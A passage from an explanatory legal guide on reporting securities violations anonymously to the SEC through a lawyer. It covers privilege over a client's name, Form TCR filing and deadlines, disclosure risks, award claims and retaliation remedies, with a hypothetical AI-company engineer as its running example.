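The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, had reached the opposite result in *Matter of Kaplan (Blumenfeld)* (1960), a case much closer to whistleblowing. A member of a fruit buyers' association told its lawyer, Julius Blumenfeld, that trucks were parking illegally under the protection of powerful politicians. Blumenfeld passed this on to city officials but would not say who had told him, and a lower court ordered him to jail. The Court of Appeals reversed the order. It reasoned that the city already had the information, so only the client's name still needed protection,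 for fear of reprisals. The client had also been trying to expose wrongdoing rather than hide it.

Kaplan is a strong precedent for a whistleblower, but it would not bind a judge enforcing a subpoena from the SEC or a federal grand jury, because federal courts apply federal privilege law when they enforce federal statutes. It could matter if an employer sued under New York law for breach of a confidentiality agreement. Baird is also limited, because the Ninth Circuit decided it under California law at a time when federal courts more often looked to state rules on privilege.

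A more recent federal decision went narrowly against the clients. In *Taylor Lohmeyer Law Firm P.L.L.C. v. United States* (2020), the IRS demanded records identifying clients for whom a Texas firm had set up offshore accounts and companies during a 23-year period. The firm claimed that all the records were privileged. The Fifth Circuit ruled against it, partly because the IRS did not know what advice each client had received, so the names alone would not reveal that advice. The full court refused to rehear the case by nine votes to eight. According to a separate opinion, the privilege still protects a name whenever it would reveal the client's confidential purpose in seeking advice. SCOTUSblog reports that the Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2021.

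None of these cases involved an SEC whistleblower, so a lawyer can't say with confidence how a federal court would rule. The lawyer can promise to keep the name from anyone who asks and to contest a subpoena, but can't promise to win. The name is much safer if nobody else has a reason to connect the lawyer with the client.

### Keeping the connection hidden

The insider should contact lawyers only from a personal device and a personal account, away from the employer's network. Work computers record searches and messages, and using one can destroy attorney-client privilege. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged because she had sent them from a company computer under a policy that allowed monitoring. For employees of AI companies, drafting a tip in the employer's own chatbot is also risky. An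 OpenAI employee who uses ChatGPT, for example, leaves the text on the company's servers, even when using a personal account at home.

A lawyer who has already written to the company on the insider's behalf, for example to negotiate severance pay, is a poor choice to file the anonymous tip. If the company later learns which lawyer filed it, it can identify the insider from the earlier letter. The insider can keep the employment lawyer for the dispute and hire a different firm to file with the SEC.

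Before taking the case, the firm has to check for conflicts of interest. Large AI companies and their investors employ many law firms, and a firm that represents the employer generally can't help someone report it. The caller can give only the employer's name at first, and withhold their own name and the details until the firm has ruled out that conflict. The firm will eventually need the client's name too, and the client can ask how many people there will see it. A caller whom the firm turns away still has some protection. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Baird* that California's privilege covers what people tell a lawyer before hiring one.

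The written agreement with the lawyer should also cover subpoenas. It can require the lawyer to tell the client at once about any demand for the name, claim the privilege, and ask for a private hearing before the judge. Durant told the court that the FBI had pressed him to identify his client without telling the client. The agreement should say who pays to contest a subpoena, because a lawyer who expects a share of an award may not have budgeted for an appeal.

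### Company documents

The D.C. Court of Appeals has explained that a document others could otherwise obtain does not become privileged just because a client gave it to a lawyer while seeking advice. An internal test report therefore remains an ordinary company record in the lawyer's files, but the client's own account of the report, written for the lawyer, is privileged.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection matters at AI companies, which treat much of their technical work as secret. But the Act doesn't excuse unauthorised access to a computer system or expressly block a claim for breach of contract.

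The safest documents to provide are the few that are directly relevant to the violation and that the insider already has permission to see at work. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a contract claim against a whistleblower who had copied about 11 gigabytes of company files, most of them irrelevant to the fraud she alleged. An AI researcher with evidence of a false statement to investors may need the test result and the email that reported it, but would rarely need source code or the model.

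The insider should talk to a lawyer before copying anything, because copying may leave a record on the company's systems. The lawyer can instead tell the SEC that a document exists and where to find it, so the agency can demand it from the company. Memos to or from the company's lawyers need particular care because they may be privileged, and the insider's lawyer may have to avoid reading them. The insider should leave the originals where they are and delete nothing, since destroying records can be a crime.

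These risks remain even if a lawyer encourages the client to collect more evidence. Platt reports that some prominent whistleblower lawyers say they routinely direct clients to gather evidence by methods that would be illegal if the SEC used them. Clients given this advice should ask whether the method is legal for a private employee and what the company could do to them if it found out.

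## Preparing and filing an anonymous tip

The client and the lawyer can prepare the tip once they have chosen which documents to use. Rule 21F-7(b), in FindLaw's copy of the regulations, requires the lawyer to represent an anonymous client in both the tip and any later award claim. Rule 21F-9 sets out the steps for filing.

### Signing and filing

The client completes Form TCR in full, including name and address, and signs a declaration under penalty of perjury that the contents are true to the best of their knowledge. The client then gives the signed original to the lawyer, who sends the SEC the same information with the lawyer's contact details in place of the client's. Rule 21F-9(c) requires this order, so a lawyer who files before receiving the signed form hasn't followed the procedure, even if the tip is accurate.

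A lawyer who files on paper has two versions of the form, and sending the SEC the one that names the client would end the client's anonymity.

By signing the declaration, the client accepts that deliberate lies in the tip, in later dealings with the SEC, or to another authority in a related case can lead to prosecution and the loss of an award. An honest mistake is not a deliberate lie, but the tip should still separate what the client saw from what they infer. For example, an engineer who ran a failed safety test knows the result but may only suspect that the chief executive received it.

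### What the lawyer certifies

The lawyer gives four undertakings, one of which concerns the client's identity. The rule requires only that the lawyer verify who the client is, but the SEC's *Form TCR* requires the lawyer to certify having viewed valid, unexpired government identification. A client whose passport has lapsed should bring another government ID that is still valid. The lawyer has to keep the signed form but doesn't have to copy the identification, so there is no need to create a second record of the client's name.

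The lawyer also certifies that they have reviewed the form and that, as far as they know, it is accurate and complete. For a tip about a failed safety test, a careful lawyer would compare the test result with the investor presentation and ask how the client got each document. A lawyer would find it hard to sign this certification if the client won't show them any evidence.

Before filing, the lawyer must obtain the client's irrevocable consent to give the SEC the signed form if the SEC has concerns that the client knowingly lied or knowingly used a false document. The rule requires only "concerns", so the SEC doesn't have to prove a lie or go to a judge first. But the consent doesn't cover requests made merely out of curiosity about the source, or because an honest tip turned out to be wrong.

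Finally, the lawyer accepts a legal duty to hand over the form within seven calendar days of receiving such a request. Weekends and holidays count, so a lawyer who receives a request on Friday 18 December 2026 has until Christmas Day. The client can't prevent this by telling the lawyer to refuse. The privilege arguments that lawyers have used against subpoenas would probably fail here too, because the client has already agreed to the disclosure. The lawyer can use the week to ask about the SEC's concerns and offer evidence that addresses them, but Rule 21F-9 doesn't provide for extra time. Clients should have the lawyer promise to tell them about a request on the day it arrives.

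### What the SEC asks for

In the central question on Form TCR, the SEC asks for all the facts of the alleged violation and the reasons for thinking it breaks the securities laws. A safety researcher needs to connect the test to a statement made to investors in this answer. The SEC also asks the client to describe the supporting material they have and give the location of any they don't have, such as a test report on a company server.

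Several other questions reveal something about the client:

- whether they are or were an officer, director, employee, consultant, contractor or lawyer of the company
- whether they reported the problem internally, to whom, and on what date
- whether they or their lawyer have given the information to another agency, and the name of the contact there
- how and from whom they obtained the information, including anything that came from a lawyer or from a conversation with a lawyer present

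The last of these can expose a colleague as well as the client. It also shows the SEC which material may be privileged.

The SEC asks about eligibility on a separate page, including whether the client works for a regulator or a foreign government, learned the information during a legally required audit, is a close relative of an SEC employee, or is under criminal investigation over the same events. It also asks whether any authority has already approached the client or the lawyer about the subject.

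Question 11 is the most useful one for an anonymous client. The SEC asks the filer to identify any document or detail that could reveal who they are, and to explain why it would do so if a third party saw it. Staff can use the answer to see which attachments need special care, but it can also help them identify the client. For example, stating that only four people received a file narrows the possibilities to those four. The lawyer can flag the file as sensitive without saying how many people received it.

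No one has to answer every question on the form, but the SEC warns that missing information may affect how it evaluates the tip. The client and the lawyer both vouch that the form is complete, so a lawyer who leaves out the date of an internal complaint should write that they are withholding it to protect the client. Wording the rest of the tip so that it doesn't reveal its source is harder when the client works in a small team.

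### Filing online or by post

The SEC's *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals* (2024), the page where people begin an online tip, says that a lawyer must complete the form for anyone who wants to file anonymously as a whistleblower. To submit the form, the filer must name at least one person, company, account or website, describe the wrongdoing, and answer whether the tip comes under the whistleblower program, according to the SEC's privacy assessment of the system.

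The lawyer should answer "yes" to the online form's question about the whistleblower program even if the client doesn't want an award. According to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024), online filers must answer "yes" to get the program's additional confidentiality.

The SEC estimates that the online form takes 30 minutes, which is plausible only if the lawyer has written everything beforehand. The session expires after 60 minutes of inactivity. The SEC also advises against characters such as angle brackets, which its system may process as code. Text pasted from a model's test log could easily contain them.

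A lawyer who files online can also print a confirmation with a submission number and a copy of the tip, and quote the number when sending more evidence later. The SEC offers no such confirmation for tips sent by post or fax, so the lawyer has to rely on a postal receipt or fax record as proof of filing. A lawyer who posts the form should check the address. The instructions on Form TCR give the SEC's headquarters in Washington, but the agency's website directs all posted tips to an office in Chantilly, Virginia, until further notice.

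### Reporting together with a colleague

Two employees who found a violation together can report it jointly. In fiscal 2025, joint whistleblowers who exposed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project received more than $4.5 million between them, according to the SEC's annual report. The paper form has space for two people and allows extra sheets for more. The online form has space for only one, so each person needs to submit a separate tip.

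The SEC tells people who file jointly to name each other in their online tips. This would identify clients who want to stay anonymous, and the instructions offer no alternative. Their lawyer should ask the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower whether the two tips can refer to each other by submission number instead. Each client should still sign a separate form and show the lawyer identification, because the lawyer has to certify both.

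Filing jointly also makes each person's anonymity depend on the other's. If one of them gives the SEC their own name, staff can ask that person who the other is.

### Sending an unsigned tip without a lawyer

Someone who sends an anonymous tip without a lawyer gives up any award and can't count on the program's additional confidentiality. SEC staff also have nobody to call with questions. This is a serious weakness in a tip about an AI safety test, because a securities investigator may not understand the result until someone explains what the test measured and what counts as failing.

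Someone who sends an anonymous tip without a lawyer may not be able to restore their claim to an award by hiring one later, because they might have missed the filing deadline by then and would have to prove that they wrote the tip. People who can't find a lawyer can protect their claim by filing a confidential submission in their own names.

### The 30-day deadline

Under Rule 21F-9(e), a person must complete the filing procedure within 30 days of first giving the SEC the information on which they base their claim. Someone who misses the deadline loses the right to an award for that information, even if they send it again on the correct form.

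An informal conversation may start the 30-day limit. In one award case the SEC described, a whistleblower's lawyer met enforcement staff to brief them on a coming tip, and staff opened a preliminary inquiry that same day. The client filed online a few days later, within the limit. If a lawyer gives staff such a preview and then spends two months perfecting the written tip, the client could lose the award.

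The SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) added a deadline waiver for some late filers. The agency must grant the waiver if the person completed the procedure within 30 days of learning about it or of hiring a lawyer for the tip, whichever came first, and if the agency can easily assemble a record that clearly shows the person would otherwise qualify.

Suppose an engineer mails an unsigned letter to the SEC on 1 March 2027, reads about Form TCR on 15 April and hires a lawyer on 10 May. The ordinary deadline passed on 31 March. The waiver period runs from 15 April, so the lawyer has until 15 May, five days after being hired. The engineer may have even less time, because the rule also counts "constructive" notice, which means the law treats people as knowing facts they could easily have found out. The SEC publishes the requirements where people begin an online tip, so it could argue that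 anyone who used the site had notice immediately.

The SEC sometimes forgives these mistakes. In November 2024 it waived the filing requirement and paid $2 million to a whistleblower whose tip had prompted an investigation and who had helped staff early in the case, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Waives TCR Filing Requirement in Awarding $2 Million to Whistleblower* (2024).

Other claimants have lost, including one who relied on a letter. The SEC replied that even if it had received the letter, it could not count it without Form TCR. The SEC (2023) cited a missing whistleblower declaration as one of several grounds for a denial that became final in November 2023. It also found that the information had neither prompted its investigation nor significantly helped it, so signing the declaration would not have changed the outcome.

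Neither claimant is known to have filed anonymously, but an anonymous client needs the same form and declaration, plus the lawyer's certificate. The SEC warns that it may not consider an anonymous whistleblower for an award if the lawyer omits the certificate. The 2020 changes also let its Office of the Whistleblower use a shorter procedure to deny claims based on tips that were not in the required form.

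### Telling another agency or a journalist first

Meeting the 30-day deadline doesn't help if investigators asked first, because the tip isn't voluntary. These investigators include the SEC, Congress, other federal agencies, state attorneys general and securities regulators.

A person who volunteers the information to one of those authorities before the SEC asks for it still counts as having come forward voluntarily. An AI company employee who reports a danger to California's Attorney General under SB 53 would therefore still meet the voluntariness requirement, but they would also have to send the tip to the SEC themselves, in the required form.

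Journalists are not on the list, and a news story can lead investigators to contact its source within days. In one case, SEC staff opened an investigation on 1 August 2021, the day an article named the source and described the allegations, and contacted the source two days later. The source filed Form TCR the day after that contact, when the SEC had already asked for information.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered a much longer delay in April 2026. A man known as John Doe had given the press evidence of a large company's misconduct. A congressional committee asked to interview him within days, and the SEC contacted him in the following months. He cooperated with both but did not file Form TCR until more than eleven months after the SEC first contacted him. He said no one had told him he might qualify for an award until a new lawyer did.

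In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rogers (2026) upheld the SEC's finding that the tip was not voluntary. Doe argued that the SEC was penalising him for speaking to the press, which would raise a First Amendment problem. Rogers answered that the SEC had refused the award because Doe delayed telling the government, and that he could have told the agency first or told the agency and the press at the same time.

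Doe won on a narrower point, and the court ordered the SEC to reconsider his request for an exemption. In that request, he had shown that he supplied critical information and that the SEC had excused others in the past. The SEC dismissed it in a footnote without discussing those earlier cases. Doe later asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal, according to the *Doe Application for Extension to File Cert* (2026).

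In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled against another man who had gone to a journalist, this time about possible foreign bribery. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that he gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the judges split two to one, with the majority holding that the man's own submission had not contributed to the case, even though what he told the journalist had started it. An SEC official had urged the journalist to have him file.

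Jones, who was dismissed from a Florida government job after a whistleblowing dispute, considers the result unjust, and it is harsh on someone whose evidence made the case possible. If Jones describes the ruling correctly, it creates a different danger from the one in the April decision. A source might lose an award even if the SEC never contacted them first, because the journalist delivered the useful information and the source's tip added nothing.

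Even a source who files a form may face this problem. In a case before the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, whistleblowers had published reports online and also filed tips. The SEC denied them awards because its staff had found the published reports independently and used them to start the investigation, according to *The Importance of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*, by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the whistleblowers. A client who wants both press coverage and an award should have the lawyer file with the SEC before any journalist publishes, and preferably before speaking to one.

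### An example from first meeting to receipt

Hanna, a hypothetical engineer, works at a publicly traded AI company. She ran a cybersecurity test that a model failed, and in January 2027 she sees an investor presentation claiming the model passed. She has told nobody outside the company.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | Hanna meets a lawyer whose firm has already checked that it doesn't represent her employer. |
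| Thursday 14 January | She hires the lawyer, who looks at her passport and checks that it is still valid. |
| Friday 22 January | They finish the draft. The lawyer compares the test result with the presentation, and they list the test result under question 11. |
| Tuesday 26 January | Hanna signs the completed Form TCR under penalty of perjury. The lawyer locks the original away. |
| Wednesday 27 January | The lawyer phones SEC enforcement staff and outlines the tip without naming her. The 30 days start, so the filing is due by Friday 26 February. |
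| Friday 29 January | The lawyer files online, answers "yes" to the whistleblower question, completes the certificate and prints the receipt. Hanna hears the submission number from the lawyer in person. |

The process takes 18 days. The phone call is optional, and if Hanna had had the lawyer file without it, the 30 days would not have started early.

If Hanna had instead spoken to a journalist on 12 January, the SEC might have traced her through the article and emailed her questions on 25 January. Her lawyer's filing on 29 January would still have met the 30-day deadline, but the SEC could have refused her an award because its questions came before the filing.

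## After filing: who can learn the name, and what protects the reporter if it comes out

After Hanna's lawyer files her tip, enforcement staff decide whether to investigate. If they do, more people may learn her name as the case goes on, though later than if she had given it to the SEC at the start.

| Stage | Who has the name after an anonymous tip | Who has it after a confidential tip |
|---|---|---|
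| Investigation | The lawyer | The SEC, and any authority it shares the name with |
| Case against the company | The lawyer, and everyone involved if the whistleblower testifies | The same as before, and the defendant if the law requires it |
| Award claim | The lawyer and the SEC | The SEC |
| Published award order | The SEC removes the name | The SEC removes the name |
| Court appeal over the award | The SEC and the court, and the public unless the court allows a pseudonym | The same |

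The lawyer may have to reveal the reporter's name earlier if a court orders it, or within seven days if the SEC suspects the reporter lied deliberately.

### Answering the SEC's questions through the lawyer

An investigator with questions contacts the lawyer, who passes them to the client and sends back the answers. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2011, staff can ask whistleblowers who want an award to explain their information, hand over anything else they have on the subject, and show that they are eligible, and they have to comply.

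If SEC staff ask why the test result counts as a failure, Hanna can explain the scoring to her lawyer, who rewrites the explanation so that staff don't see her phrasing. A question about how the client knows the result is harder to answer without identifying Hanna, because only she ran the test. The lawyer can say that the client has first-hand knowledge and decline to go further, but can't invent another source. The SEC treats representing a whistleblower as practising before it, and can bar lawyers from doing so for misconduct.

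Working through a lawyer may reduce the award, because the SEC pays more to people who help a lot during an investigation. According to the SEC's annual report for fiscal 2025, a whistleblower who gives only limited help can lose the presumption of a 30% award on smaller claims. One group that shared about $12 million had met enforcement staff many times. A lawyer can still pass on much of the help the SEC values, such as the names of key witnesses or advice on what to subpoena, but teaching an investigator how a safety evaluation works takes longer through a lawyer. The lawyer could arrange a phone call in which Hanna doesn't give her name, but staff would hear her voice and might recognise it later.

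SEC investigators could well interview Hanna, because they may summon everyone on the test team without knowing that one of them wrote the tip. She would have to tell the truth, since lying to federal investigators is a crime. Her employer might offer her one of its own lawyers for the interview, and that lawyer would hear everything she said. She should talk to her whistleblower lawyer before accepting.

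SEC staff sometimes want to show a whistleblower non-public information from the investigation, and they can first ask the whistleblower to sign a confidentiality agreement. Hanna's signature would reveal her name, so her lawyer would need to agree on another arrangement with the SEC or decline the information.

### When the SEC may disclose who the whistleblower is

The SEC must withhold information that could identify a whistleblower only if the whistleblower filed online or on Form TCR. Rule 21F-7(a), in FindLaw's copy, lists three exceptions.

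The SEC may give information that could reveal the reporter's identity to a defendant when the law requires it in a public case brought by the SEC or another authority. The SEC's example is a criminal prosecution, in which the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. That right doesn't extend to everyone who helped start the investigation. If prosecutors can prove from emails and other employees' testimony that an executive lied to investors, they don't need to call the person who sent the tip.

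A company that is only under investigation can't use this exception because no public case exists yet, and if it settles, it may never be able to. Kohn and Yoder (2026) attach an SEC order about one such case to their *Petition for Review*. The SEC opened the case, against a subsidiary of the asset manager DWS, and settled it the same day for $19 million, so the subsidiary never reached the stage where a defendant can demand evidence.

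The SEC may also share identifying information with other authorities when it decides that this is necessary to carry out the Exchange Act and protect investors. They include:

- the Justice Department
- federal and state regulators
- self-regulatory organisations, such as stock exchanges
- the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors
- state attorneys general, for criminal investigations
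- foreign securities and law enforcement authorities

The American recipients take on the SEC's duty of confidentiality, but the foreign ones don't. One commenter on the 2010 proposal complained that whistleblowers would simply have to trust another country's regulators. The SEC had proposed that it "may" decide what assurances to get from foreign authorities. It changed "may" to "will" in the final rule, but set no minimum. Several leading AI companies have offices in London, so a tip about one of them might interest British regulators too.

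SEC staff don't have to warn whistleblowers before sharing their names, but they sometimes ask for consent. Desiree Fixler, the whistleblower in the DWS case, had already told her story to *The Wall Street Journal* when staff asked for her consent to identify her to the Justice Department, which she gave by email. A lawyer can cite her case when asking staff to seek a client's consent first, though it doesn't show that they would do so for someone whose name was still secret.

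The last exception covers disclosures under the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts what federal agencies may reveal from their records about individuals. That Act has a long list of exceptions, including court orders, requests from congressional committees, and "routine uses" that the agency has announced in advance, so it is hard to predict who might receive a name this way. But a company can't get the name through a public records request, because Congress exempted whistleblowers' identities from the Freedom of Information Act.

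### What the SEC can reveal when it never had the name

If Hanna files anonymously, the SEC can share only her lawyer's name, her tip, her documents, her lawyer's answers, and whatever its staff have guessed about her. Rule 21F-7(a) protects any of this that could identify her. A prosecutor who receives the file and wants her name would have to get it from her lawyer, perhaps with a grand jury subpoena, and the lawyer could then try to claim privilege.

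Anonymous filing also protects a whistleblower from mistakes and misconduct inside the SEC. In a 2013 case, enforcement staff accidentally gave the other side 11 privileged emails, including one containing a whistleblower's complaint forwarded from the agency's tip database. The other side's lawyers alerted the staff on 18 January. Twelve days later, some of the people the SEC was pursuing attached one of the emails to an unsealed filing. The SEC eventually obtained an order to protect the material, according to Mondaq's *SEC Inadvertently Produces Whistleblower Complaint But Then Obtains Protective Relief*.

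The SEC's inspector general has also found that a former enforcement lawyer misused sensitive data on whistleblowers' identities, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC whistleblower IDs misused by staff attorney*. Whistleblowers who withhold their names from the SEC avoid this risk, but a document can still identify them. Orrick's *And the Whistle Blows…* describes how an SEC lawyer showed a notebook to an executive of Pipeline Trading Systems, who recognised the handwriting.

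### What courts do when a defendant demands the name

Once the SEC has filed a contested case, the defendant can ask the court for evidence, including the source of the tip. The SEC can resist by claiming the informer's privilege, which lets the government withhold the identity of people who report crimes and other violations to it. In the SEC's own administrative proceedings, its rules also let staff withhold documents that would reveal a confidential source.

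Westlaw Journal White-Collar Crime (2016) sets out the limits of the informer's privilege. The privilege covers only communications that would tend to reveal who the informer is, and it ends once the government has disclosed the name. A court will override it if the informer's identity is "relevant and helpful to the defense" or essential to a fair decision. The defendant must show this with more than speculation.

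The Supreme Court set that standard in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), a drug case in which the informer was the only other participant in the crime. Police officers had watched the deal, but only Roviaro and the informer could contradict or add to their evidence, so Roviaro had an obvious need for the name. A company accused of lying about a failed test would find it harder to show such a need, because whether it lied depends on the test result and the presentation, however the SEC heard about them. It would have a better argument if the SEC relied on the whistleblower's memory of a conversation that nobody recorded.

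Private plaintiffs can't use the government's privilege. When shareholders sued the ratings company Arbitron, their complaint relied on 11 "Confidential Informants", all former employees. The court ordered the shareholders to identify all of them, though it gave the shareholders more time to show that naming the informants could lead to retribution, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Securities Action Plaintiff Required to Identify Confidential Informants*. An insider who talks to shareholders' lawyers as well as the SEC therefore gives the company another way to learn their name.

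A defendant may also look for records outside the SEC. During the SEC's case over an alleged $73 million fraud at Princeton Alternative Funding, a New Jersey federal judge ordered a retired Latham & Watkins lawyer to hand over his communications with two whistleblowers. *Ex-Latham Atty Must Turn Over SEC Whistleblower Docs* (Corso, 2024) reports that one of the two had dropped his objections. Three months later, a magistrate judge in the same case refused to make the SEC produce its lawyers' notes of witness interviews, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Princeton Alternative Funding LLC et al*. The notes were work product, which is material that lawyers prepare for litigation and that opponents usually can't obtain.

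The work product doctrine may help whistleblowers too. BofI Federal Bank sued its former internal auditor, Charles Erhart, and sought what he had sent to government agencies. According to Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, a magistrate judge's ruling suggests that the doctrine can protect such disclosures. BofI already knew who Erhart was, so the ruling is weak evidence of how well a court would protect a name. But it is a reason for Hanna's lawyer to mark drafts of the tip as work product.

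### Claiming the award and proving identity

After a case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a Notice of Covered Action on its website. Whistleblowers then have 90 calendar days to apply on Form WB-APP, according to the SEC's *Claim an Award*. The SEC posts these notices whether or not a tip played a part in the case, so Hanna's lawyer has to watch the list and work out which notice matches her tip.

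After anonymous whistleblowers put their names on the application form, the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower verifies their identity in whatever way it finds acceptable. They give up their anonymity before knowing whether the SEC will pay, and can't get it back if the SEC refuses. If the notice doesn't match the tip well, a whistleblower who still works at the company may reasonably decide not to apply.

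Fixler filed her tip in August 2021 and her award claim in November 2023, and the SEC issued its final denial in April 2026. Someone who filed anonymously on the same dates would have kept their name from the SEC for 27 months, until the award claim. The SEC would then have known the name for the 29 months before the denial.

More people see the name while the SEC considers the claim. Fixler objected that one official on the panel reviewing her claim had been a partner at a law firm that represented the company in employment matters while she was bringing a case against it. The SEC saw no reason to doubt the official's impartiality. It said that the company would not pay the award and that, by law, the agency would not tell the company the outcome. An anonymous claimant might worry more about a lawyer whose old firm represented the company seeing their name than about bias, and can ask who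 is on the panel before filing the form.

If the SEC pays, the whistleblower's bank sees the money arrive, and the whistleblower has to report it to the tax authorities as income.

### What the published orders leave out

The SEC blacks out identifying details in the award orders it publishes. In an order of 29 June 2026, it called two people whose claims it denied "Claimant 1" and "Claimant 6", and concealed even the name of the enforcement case (SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2026)). After an earlier award of $20 million, Keith Paul Bishop complained in *SEC Hands Out Millions While Leaving Public In Dark* that the public couldn't learn the company, the information, the type of case or the percentage the SEC had paid.

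Even a redacted order can help people narrow down who the whistleblower is. In April 2026 the SEC awarded a whistleblower more than $50 million without naming their employer. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reports that the case involved a company misleading investors about the success of one of its units, and that executives had settled too. Because an award can't exceed 30% of the money collected, the authorities must have collected at least $167 million. Few cases fit that description, so staff at the company might recognise it and try to work out which colleague received the award.

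Names also get out in other ways. *Identities of SEC Whistleblower and Respondent Bank Outed*, a post on the securities lawyer's blog BrokeAndBroker, describes how its author learned the names of a claimant and a bank that the SEC was supposed to keep secret.

### If the employer finds out

If an employer fires, demotes, threatens or harasses a whistleblower for reporting to the SEC, Dodd-Frank lets the whistleblower sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. The whistleblower generally has six years to sue.

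Dodd-Frank's protection applies only to people who have gone to the SEC. Digital Realty Trust, a property company, fired its vice president Paul Somers in 2014, soon after he told senior management about suspected securities violations. The Supreme Court held unanimously in February 2018 that he couldn't use the Dodd-Frank remedy because he hadn't told the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

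The SEC later rewrote Rule 21F-2 to match. FindLaw's copy of the rule requires employees to have given the SEC information in writing before the retaliation. Hanna's lawyer phoned the SEC on Wednesday 27 January and filed the tip on Friday 29 January. If her employer had fired her on the Thursday, she would have had no Dodd-Frank claim, because the SEC had nothing from her in writing. This is another reason for her lawyer to file the tip without phoning first.

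Hanna can now use her lawyer's receipt to prove that the SEC had the tip by 29 January, and the original form she signed on 26 January to prove that the tip was hers. An employee who reports anonymously without a lawyer could qualify for the same protection, since Rule 21F-2 doesn't require employees to meet the conditions for an award to be protected. But that employee might have no way to prove that they wrote the tip.

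The SEC can also take action against the employer itself. In 2016 a maker of casino gaming equipment paid $500,000 to settle charges that it had retaliated against an employee who raised concerns about its accounting with managers, its complaint hotline and the SEC. The SEC didn't allege that the accounting broke the law, according to Debevoise's *SEC Brings First Stand-Alone Anti-Retaliation Enforcement Action Under Dodd-Frank* (2016). Such a case can punish the employer without the employee having to sue, but the fine goes to the government and doesn't replace the employee's salary.

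### Proving that the employer knew

To win, Hanna would also have to show that the company punished her because of her report. Anonymity makes this difficult, because the company can say it did not know she had made one.

A former chief marketing officer lost his Dodd-Frank whistleblower claim in *Cellucci v. O'Leary* (2020). He said he had complained to the SEC in March 2019 about the chief executive of the technology company that later fired him. The New York federal court found that he hadn't explained what he told the SEC or how the conduct he reported broke securities law. He also hadn't told anyone at the company about his concerns. Since the SEC must keep such complaints confidential, the court saw no plausible way for the company to have learned of his, according to Proskauer's *SDNY Dismisses Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claim for Lack of Protected Activity and Causation*.

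The court dismissed the case before the employee could demand the company's internal records. An anonymous whistleblower therefore needs some evidence, before suing, that the employer knew they had made the report. A message in which a manager writes "it must have been Hanna" would be enough to start with. A sudden bad review a week after the SEC's first subpoena might also be enough if the manager had been asking who opened the test file. A company's search for the source can itself violate Rule 21F-17(a), as the SEC found in its case against the bank HomeStreet.

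Employees of listed companies may find it easier to prove their case if they also complained inside the company. They don't have to show that the employer knew about the SEC tip, because the Supreme Court explained in *Digital Realty* that Dodd-Frank protects someone who reports both to the SEC and internally, even if the employer punishes them only for the internal report (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, 2018).

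Suppose Hanna tells her manager in February that the investor presentation is false, and the company fires her for it in March. She can sue under Dodd-Frank, because her tip reached the SEC in January. Rule 21F-2 would protect her even if she had told her manager before filing the tip, as long as she filed it before the company acted against her. But an internal complaint makes her an obvious suspect when the SEC starts asking questions.

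This route depends on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects internal complaints mainly at listed companies and their subsidiaries. An employee of Google, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet, could use it, but an OpenAI employee generally could not while OpenAI remains private.

Sarbanes-Oxley also gives employees of listed companies a separate claim that requires no report to the SEC. They have only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can recover only their actual losses, according to the ABA Journal. But the standard of proof is lower, because they need only show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. Hanna's lawyer should note the 180-day deadline on the day she loses her job, because the much longer Dodd-Frank deadline can make it easy to miss.

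### Suing without giving a name

A retaliation suit normally makes the whistleblower's name public because federal court rules require a complaint to name the parties, but judges can allow a pseudonym. Courts in Washington, D.C., consider whether the person wants to protect something highly personal or merely avoid criticism, whether naming them risks physical or mental harm, and whether secrecy would be unfair to the other side. They also consider whether a child is involved and whether the opponent is the government. Courts often treat career damage as insufficient, even when an engineer reasonably fears that other AI companies won't hire her.

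Even if a judge lets her use a pseudonym, it hides her identity only from the public, because the company needs to know who she is to defend its decision to fire her.

Pseudonyms work better in disputes with the SEC over an award, because the agency already has the name and the employer isn't involved. The D.C. Circuit decided John Doe's appeal in April 2026 in an opinion by Judge Rogers that named neither him nor the company. Whistleblowers have to ask for this protection. When the SEC sent Fixler its final decision, it warned that it would treat her as having waived confidentiality for the appeal if she appealed in her own name without promptly seeking a protective order from the court. She appealed under her own name because she had little confidentiality left to protect.

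Courts sometimes refuse requests to sue anonymously. According to Law360's *Unnamed Auditor Suing PCAOB Ordered To Disclose Identity*, a federal judge in Washington ordered disclosure of the name of an auditor who was challenging disciplinary proceedings by the accounting regulator. A whistleblower would have a more sympathetic case, since the auditor was fighting accusations rather than making them.

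Some employment contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration. The Second Circuit held in *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019) that employers can enforce this requirement for Dodd-Frank retaliation claims but not for Sarbanes-Oxley claims. Arbitration would keep Hanna's name out of public court records, but no judge or jury would hear the case.

### Employees whom the employer only suspects

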